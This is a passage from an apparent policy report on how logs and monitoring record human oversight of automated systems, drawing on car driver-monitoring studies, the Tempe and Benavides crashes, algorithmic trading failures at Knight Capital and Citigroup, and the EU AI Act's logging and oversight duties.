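Many ordinary cars now have driver monitoring, which uses sensors to estimate whether a driver supervising automation is paying attention. It is meant to detect the lapses of attention that California's reports miss. It matters most in cars with partial automation, which steer and keep their speed and distance while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a car can only infer attention from behavior.

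### How a car estimates attention

The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A driver's hands apply small forces to the wheel, and if the sensor detects none for a long time, the software treats this as a sign that the hands are off the wheel. However, a hand resting lightly on the wheel may apply too little force to register, and force from a knee may be counted as a hand.

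Newer systems point a small camera at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the road ahead, a mirror or the driver's lap. It also measures how far the eyelids close, and for how long, to detect sleepiness. If dark sunglasses hide the eyes, the software may have only the position of the head, and can miss a driver who glances down without moving their head.

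If the software infers that the driver isn't paying attention, the car issues reminders that become harder to ignore. Mueller and colleagues describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, which relied on torque at the time:

| Stage | What the driver sees and hears | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| First reminder | Grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly | About 15 seconds |
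| Second reminder | Red hands, faster flashing and one short tone | About 10 seconds |
| Third reminder | Two short tones | Leads rapidly to lockout |
| Lockout | Large red hands and a continuous tone, while the car slows down | Autopilot stays off for the rest of the drive |

The software can also skip stages. In three cases it went straight from the first reminder to lockout.

### What the rules require, and what survives

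Two United Nations regulations set standards for these systems in the countries that apply them, including the EU's members but not the United States. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver may look away but must be able to take over on request. The driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must issue a warning and, within 15 seconds, ask the driver to take over.

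UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that the driver has to supervise constantly. The car must check for inattention, issue escalating warnings, and make a controlled stop if the driver never responds.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes further but has no legal force. It gives cars credit for detecting when a driver looks away for three seconds or more at once, or glances away repeatedly for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. It also tests whether cars detect phone use, drowsiness and sleep.

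Very little of this information survives for an investigator:

| Record | What it holds about the driver | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction warning system, compulsory on new cars in the EU | Estimates of where the driver is looking | EU law requires immediate deletion after processing |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and accelerator use in the last 5 seconds before a crash | Until a later event overwrites it, or permanently if an airbag goes off |
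| Data storage under Regulation 157 | Times at which the system went on or off or asked the driver to take over, with reasons | National law decides; in Germany, six months, or three years after an accident |
| Carmaker's own crash data | Whatever the company chooses to collect | Whatever the company decides |

A car's event data recorder is roughly equivalent to a flight data recorder but stores far less. A 2024 US rule will extend the recording from 5 seconds before a crash to 20 on future models, but neither version records where the driver was looking. The log required by Regulation 157 can show that the car issued a takeover request because the driver was unavailable, but not the observations that led the system to classify the driver that way.

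European cars are getting better at tracking drivers' eyes, but the law requires them to discard the results. Privacy is a good reason for this, since few people would want a permanent record of where they looked on every journey. Without that record, investigators usually have to find another way to tell whether a driver was watching the road.

### Drivers who learned the sequence

Mueller and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied how drivers adapt to reminders. MIT lent Tesla Model 3s to volunteers for a month each. The analysis covers 14 of them, none of whom had used partial automation before. Cameras filmed the driver, the display and the road. Annotators coded the drivers' hands, glances and activities frame by frame, from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it.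 The cars issued 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles on Autopilot.

The drivers got better at answering the reminders but spent less time supervising the car. Between the first week and the fourth, the estimated rate of reminders that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated.

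Only four drivers were locked out, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The weekly count fell from nine to four, two and then one. Long lapses became rarer, which is a real benefit, but short ones became more common, so judging supervision by lockouts alone would overstate the improvement.

The study also shows that torque is only loosely related to attention. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage reminders where annotators could see their hands, and in eight of the nine lockouts that annotators could code. Drivers also stopped 126 reminders with a knee or another part of the body, and 554 by turning a scroll wheel, which Autopilot accepts as a sign of attention. The reminders themselves drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during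 it, because many turned to the display.

The sample was small, with 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and the researchers examined only the moments around reminders. Data were scarcest for the lockouts, the most important events, with no usable record of the driver's gaze in 11 of 16. Darkness and sunglasses were common causes of missing gaze data. A companion study of Volvo's system also found a lot of inattention. One of its three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

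### Looking without taking it in

Drivers can't satisfy a camera with a knee or a scroll wheel, but they can look at a hazard and still not act. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Seventy-six people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

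A gaze log would have shown 21 drivers looking where they should. They most likely saw the object and expected the car to respond to it. That expectation is close to automation bias, and no camera can distinguish it from careful supervision until the driver should have braked.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, was alone in the car. The NTSB's accident report of 2019 combines the car's log with video from a camera that faced her:

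| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The car predicts a collision, but its software holds back hard braking for one second, as designed |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

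Together, the log and the video are far better evidence about human oversight than any disengagement count. The log shows that the car gave Vasquez no useful warning, and the video shows that she wasn't watching the road when she could have seen Herzberg. Without the video, an investigator might have concluded that Vasquez was paying attention but didn't have time to react.

The video didn't show what Vasquez was looking at. Police obtained Hulu records showing that her account had been streaming a television talent show until about the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers argued that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone. She wasn't looking at the road in either account, but her lawyers' account would put more of the responsibility on Uber. Prosecutors decided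 in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber could have used the same camera to check on its drivers, but the NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Vasquez looked away for about a third of that trip. If her earlier drives were similar, a few random checks would probably have revealed the problem. The company had also stopped putting a second person in the car.

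### Benavides v. Tesla

In the next case, the car had no record of the driver's gaze, and the parties disputed for years whether its maker had the crash data. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

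The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the display had warned McGee that the cruise control wouldn't brake while he was overriding its speed. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, but no cause was recorded.

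Tesla's log also showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months, or roughly once per 100-mile commute. Tesla calls these lockouts "strikeouts". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

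These entries are good evidence of a habit, but they don't show where McGee was looking in the last few seconds. The best evidence of that is his emergency call, in which he said he had dropped his phone and was looking down. As in Tempe, the company had evidence of poor supervision and did little with it. The court notes that Tesla recorded McGee's misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

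Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims' side, argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in effect on the day of the crash, because a different rule would have changed when the strikeouts occurred. Judge Beth Bloom called this argument persuasive but let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She observed that Tesla had since adopted such a policy, which made it hard for the company to argue that suspensions had no effect on drivers.

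### Who held the crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla compiles a "snapshot", a package of data from which engineers can produce a video of what the car detected and planned. Lawyers for the victims of one such crash began asking for the crash data and this video in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its indexes and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that the car had transmitted it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the start.

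Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that an anonymous hacker found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory. Tesla's servers had confirmed receiving the data moments after the crash, and the car had then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and trying to destroy it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. Judge Bloom reviewed the depositions and found negligence, but too little evidence of intent. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, but ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering and analysing the data.

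Each side then used the snapshot to support its own account. In the video, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which are 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. The victims' lawyers stressed that the car had detected the danger without warning McGee. Tesla stressed that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and McGee had conceded that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away. Both points are consistent with the data. The record could establish what happened, but the jury still had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore.

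In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left it owing $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the case page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal.

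The victims' side obtained the snapshot only because the car's computer survived and the police kept it for five years. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. An expendable weapon would be destroyed in use, leaving no second copy to find. Altmann's proposal for inspectors to collect hashes early would help, because a hash collected on the night of the crash would have shown that the file existed. But the system would have to send the hash automatically, before anyone had a reason to discard the file.

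### Investigations of hands-free systems

Some newer systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so they depend heavily on the camera to monitor the driver. On 31 March 2026 the NTSB (2026) published its report on two fatal crashes, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, in which Fords using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. According to the NTSB, the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The agency also found distraction, "likely from cell phone use", so investigators could name only a probable source even though the car monitored its driver.

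Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's finding that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction", and Ford's reply that there were no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the systems can't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one holding a phone up in front of their face. A camera that estimates gaze direction doesn't measure how far away the driver is looking.

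The NTSB also criticised the lack of any federal requirement for these systems to record data. In its letter to the transport secretary, it added that manufacturers weren't adequately aware of crashes they had to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. It recommended compulsory recording, automatic crash notification and better detection of distraction. Shepardson reports that NHTSA promised to review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations of its own pending.

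NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, which still requires supervision. Electrek reports that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles. It concerns how the system copes with poor visibility, which is mainly a question about the machine rather than the driver. In another recent case, simple pedal data were more useful than gaze data would have been. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver who crashed into a Texas family's home had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot.

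### A gaze log for a weapons operator

Gaze data help most with the third question, what the person was shown and could have done. A gaze log, used with a copy of the drone operator's screen, would show which parts of the screen the operator looked at during the nine seconds before pressing approve, and for how long. It might show six seconds on the truck, two on the timer and one on the buttons, or no time on the truck. The log would need to be synchronised with the copy of the screen, because a reviewer can't interpret a gaze position without knowing what was displayed there at that moment.

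Eye tracking would be too imprecise for some details in a small image. A tracker with an error of one degree can be off by about 1.1 centimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away. If the truck is two centimetres long on the screen, the log may show that the operator looked at it, but not whether they looked at the load or the cab.

On the fourth question, whether the person exercised judgement, a record of where they looked is better evidence that they didn't than that they did. Suppose that 95% of careful operators and 60% of careless ones look at the target for at least three seconds. A reviewer who initially thinks the two types equally likely should raise the chance that an operator is careful from 50% to only 61% after seeing a three-second look, but lower it to 11% if there was no such look. The percentages are invented, but Victor and colleagues' results suggest that many people who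 aren't ready to intervene will still be looking in the right place.

Looking away is also weaker evidence of neglect in a weapons operator than in a driver. A driver who looks down for six seconds has stopped supervising the car, but an operator who looks away may be checking a map or listening to a commander. A reviewer would need a record of the other screens and the radio to tell whether the operator was neglecting the task.

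Operators would probably adapt if commanders scored them on their gaze. The Autopilot drivers changed their behavior noticeably after about a week, and an operator who knew that three seconds counted as a proper look could easily look for that long. In the example, the share of careless operators who pass would rise from 60% towards 100%, so a pass would do almost nothing to distinguish careful operators from careless ones.

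The log might be more useful for tracking a whole unit over time, without scoring anyone. If the median time operators spent looking at each target fell from six seconds in January to two in June, with similar targets and the same display, they would almost certainly be checking less. A run of approvals doesn't show which nominations were bad, but a reviewer wouldn't need to know that to see the decline in checking.

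## Record-keeping and supervision in algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets at least some details of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. Orders can go out far faster than anyone can read them. When a fault struck the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, its system made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second for 45 minutes. People therefore supervise mainly by setting limits in advance, watching the totals and stopping the program if something goes wrong. Of the civilian fields, this is the closest in speed to weapons that attack without a person approving each engagement.

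Some firms make a trader authorise orders before they go out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, still counts this as algorithmic trading. According to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a program determined details of the order, even though a trader approved it. By the same reasoning, the choice of target in the truck case would still be the software's after the operator pressed approve.

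### The European rules

The main EU rule on algorithmic trading is Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive on financial markets. It requires firms to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls that keep erroneous orders out of the market. Regulators can ask a firm to describe its strategies, limits and tests. High-frequency firms, which send very large numbers of orders at great speed, must also hand over their order records on request. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, sets out the details. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

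Before an algorithm trades, the firm must test it away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of trading venues it can use. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when it changed, who made the change and who approved it. After a failure, an investigator can use these records to find the person who approved the version that was running.

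Once the algorithm is live, automatic controls check each order before it leaves the firm. They block orders that are too large or priced outside a set range, as well as excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and, at a preset number, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm can release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

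The trader in charge of the algorithm watches the trading in real time, as do risk staff who don't report to that trader and can challenge them. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's rate, an alert at the five-second limit would have come after about 7,400 trades, so the people watching can only limit the damage from a fault that the automatic controls miss.

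If staff decide to stop trading, they need what the regulation calls kill functionality, the ability to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. It can't reverse completed trades. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order. This helps to assign blame afterwards and lets staff shut down one faulty algorithm without cancelling the firm's other orders.

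Every year the firm assesses its own compliance. Its risk managers write a validation report, any internal auditors check it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes from the previous six months.

### Order records and clocks

A high-frequency firm must record each order immediately after submitting it, and keep the record for five years. The regulation prescribes 63 fields in a common format. These matter most for human oversight:

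| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Investment decision within firm | A code for the person or algorithm responsible for the decision to trade |
| Execution within firm | A code for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade |
| Date and time | When the firm made the decision, submitted the order and received each reply |
| Event | Whether the order was new, changed, cancelled, rejected or filled |
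| Sequence number | The position of the event in the series |

If an algorithm decides to buy 2,000 shares, sends the order and cancels it 0.3 seconds later, an investigator could identify the algorithm, find its owner in the firm's files and follow each step. California's disengagement reports, by contrast, let each company describe the causes in its own words.

However, if a person and an algorithm both took part in executing a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible and enters only that one's code. An engagement record with a similar field could list the operator who approved the target and omit the software that chose it, or the other way round.

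The format also has separate codes for order changes made by an exchange's staff and those made by its computers, but it doesn't make this distinction for the trading firm. A cancellation by an alarmed trader gets the same event code as a routine one by the algorithm. No field records what was on the trader's screen, and the regulation's article on real-time monitoring doesn't require a record of how staff responded to each alert.

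Investigators can put events at different firms in order only if the firms' clocks agree. A companion regulation of 2017 allowed a high-frequency firm's clocks to differ from Coordinated Universal Time by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). The limit was one millisecond for most other automated trading and one second for trading by voice. Two high-frequency firms could both comply with clocks 200 microseconds apart, so investigators couldn't use timestamps closer together than that to prove which firm acted first.

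Weapons need an agreed limit on clock error, though probably not one measured in microseconds. If the clocks on the drone and the operator's console could each be wrong by a second, the logs could show a launch 1.5 seconds before the operator's approval, even if the operator had approved it first.

### The American rules

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

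The European regulation requires a named person lower in the firm to sign off on each software change, while the American rule requires one signature, from the chief executive. That signature can mean very little, as the SEC's settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) shows. The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The wording was a drafting error that the chief executive didn't notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

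The American system goes further in collecting order data. In July 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows each order from the broker to its execution or cancellation. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. American regulators can search it without first asking a firm for its files, so they can look for problems that the firm hasn't noticed or reported. But the plan that the SEC approved in 2016 allowed brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, 500 times the European limit for high-frequency firms.

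### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SMARS servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

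In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's eight servers but missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required one to. On the morning of 1 August the server without the new code received orders carrying the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market, with no counter to stop it.

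The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Without admitting or denying the findings, it later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The records are strong evidence of what the machine did. The SEC could trace the fault through nine years of software changes to the server that caused it. The records also show that staff had a chance to prevent it. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

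The emails prove that information was available, but they are weaker evidence that a reasonable person would have understood it. Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier, so a message that it was disabled could have seemed reassuring. The SEC mainly faulted the firm for not making the messages part of its monitoring, and that criticism seems right. Similarly, if an engagement record listed every message sent to an operator, a reviewer would need to know which ones the operator was supposed to read.

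After the market opened, senior staff noticed a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display that limit or generate automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The router stayed connected while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because the old function then started on those servers too.

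These people were attentive, and a log of their interventions would show that. But they hadn't correctly diagnosed the problem and, the SEC found, lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A kill function is of limited use if staff don't know when to use it, and a record that someone intervened doesn't show that the intervention was sensible.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

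On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, traces what happened to it in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

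| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by blocks that traders can't override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before its trader cancelled the rest of the order. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

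The trader missed the error partly because they checked the basket's size in only one field, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the firm's financial soundness, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without scrolling. The one warning about the basket's total value, a message that the value could not be found, was at the bottom of the list.

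The times alone show that the trader didn't read the list. The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and the orders began trading at 08:56:40, which left at most about 40 seconds to read 711 warnings, or nearly 18 a second. An auditor could run this check on every override without knowing anything about the trades, and could also use it to identify a weapons operator who approves a target faster than anyone could read the screen.

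Bad design was only part of the problem. After the override, a final confirmation box correctly showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked OK, perhaps partly out of habit. After an earlier incident on the same desk, in November 2020, a trader had told the firm that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also found in 2020 that managers in a related business didn't monitor overrides of soft blocks, including in this order system. Monitoring could have shown the firm how often traders dismissed warnings.

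The people monitoring the trades did no better. Within six seconds of the start, the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that normally watched them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up. As the market fell, the covering desk phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why, even though its own system showed that the alerts were linked to a single trader. A separate control team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

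The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. An auditor who checked only whether the system had produced alerts on time would have rated the monitoring highly. To tell whether anyone was supervising, the auditor would also need to know who was on duty, what the software filtered out and how long people took to respond.

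The simplest remedy was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added a $4 billion block 11 days after the incident. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the case as that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

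### How firms comply now

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than in the FCA's 2018 review. Most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, and many inventories stated who owned each algorithm and who could operate it.

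However, some inventories didn't name the approved operators, and some firms hadn't clearly documented who was responsible for the controls. At some firms, compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Sometimes a few people had to investigate a very large number of alerts about possible market abuse. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA confirmed that it had asked two of the firms for attestations, formal assurances that they would make progress.

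These results are encouraging, but the FCA relied mainly on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with a data request and meetings. A compliance review before Knight's failure also concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not examine what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

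ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review by national regulators, following the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA now advises that a block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to continue, such as retyping the order's details. It also wants repeated soft warnings to alert the staff who monitor trading. The guidance isn't binding.

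Retyping the order would probably have exposed Citigroup's mistake, because the trader would have had to look at the two fields again. Retyping also makes the risky choice take more effort than the safe one. But if harmless warnings appear many times a day, traders will probably learn to retype without thinking, so firms also need to limit the number of warnings.

Algorithms that learn from data are harder to keep under review. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. The EU AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk.

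### Records that others can check

The exchange keeps its own record of a trading firm's orders, and brokers and clearing firms may too. The European regulation requires firms to compare their logs with these outside records, and to do so in real time if the other party supplies them that way. A firm that invented or deleted an order would therefore have to explain why the exchange's records differed.

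An exchange's record is a stronger safeguard than the hashes in Altmann's proposal because it can also reveal that a firm's log was false from the start. Attacks lack this safeguard because no neutral party receives the command to fire and keeps its own copy.

The regulator's power to demand records matters as much as the second copy. In the Benavides case, the victims' lawyers needed a car's computer to prove that Tesla had the crash data. A financial regulator, by contrast, can demand an order record that the firm is legally required to keep, in a format the regulator can already read.

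However, outside records cover only what left the firm. The European exchanges could confirm every share that Citigroup sold, but the regulators had to rely on Citigroup's own systems and staff for evidence of the pop-up, the misleading value and the alerts that nobody escalated.

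## Logging and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs from the systems it treats as high-risk, in areas from hiring to border checks, but in most cases it doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain. European trading rules, which cover a much narrower range of decisions, prescribe 63 fields for every order that a high-frequency firm sends. The Act also requires human oversight as a separate duty, and connects it to logging only in the rules for systems that recognise people at a distance.

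The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. If a software firm sells a haulage company a program that ranks job applicants, the software firm is the provider and the haulage company is the deployer.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, border control and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces). Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. It also includes civil aircraft and cars, but the logging and oversight duties will affect them only once lawmakers write similar requirements into aviation and vehicle law. AI trading isn't currently classed as high-risk. For now, the Act therefore adds little to the records of pilots, drivers and traders.

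### What providers and deployers have to do

The European Commission publishes the official text article by article. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or might undergo a substantial modification;
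- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

All three concern the behavior of the system, and none mentions checking whether anyone supervised it.

Supervision comes under *Article 14*, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

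- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A provider could probably meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning and some training, and neither guarantees that the overseer will catch an error. The override and the stop button are much easier to inspect. But all five items on the list are abilities, and an overseer who has them may not use them.

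Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that overseers need enough knowledge and authority to question an output. A junior recruiter who has to justify to a manager every departure from a program's ranking of candidates can override the program, but has little authority in practice.

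Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. Six months is short compared with the five years required for records of trading orders. An auditor following Altmann's plan, which allows a delay of up to about a year, might arrive after the deployer had deleted the logs. A rejected applicant could also find them gone, because people often suspect discrimination only after comparing their experience with others'.

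Deployers must cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documents through those authorities. A police force doesn't have to include sensitive operational data when it reports a risk or a serious incident.

### The new timetable

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in the products in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation didn't change the wording of the four articles, but for AI in products it allows the Commission to limit the logging and oversight duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

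Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, it must meet them only once its design changes significantly, and new copies of the same model are also exempt. A ranking program first sold in November 2027 could stay in use for years without the logs. Providers update software often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

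The postponement may also affect the Act's right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that this right has applied since August 2026, 16 months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support an explanation. A company might even argue that the right has no effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start on the later date.

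### A log of one hiring decision

Suppose the haulage company receives 400 applications for a depot manager job. In March 2028 the program gives application 217 a low score and recommends rejection, and the recruiter rejects it.

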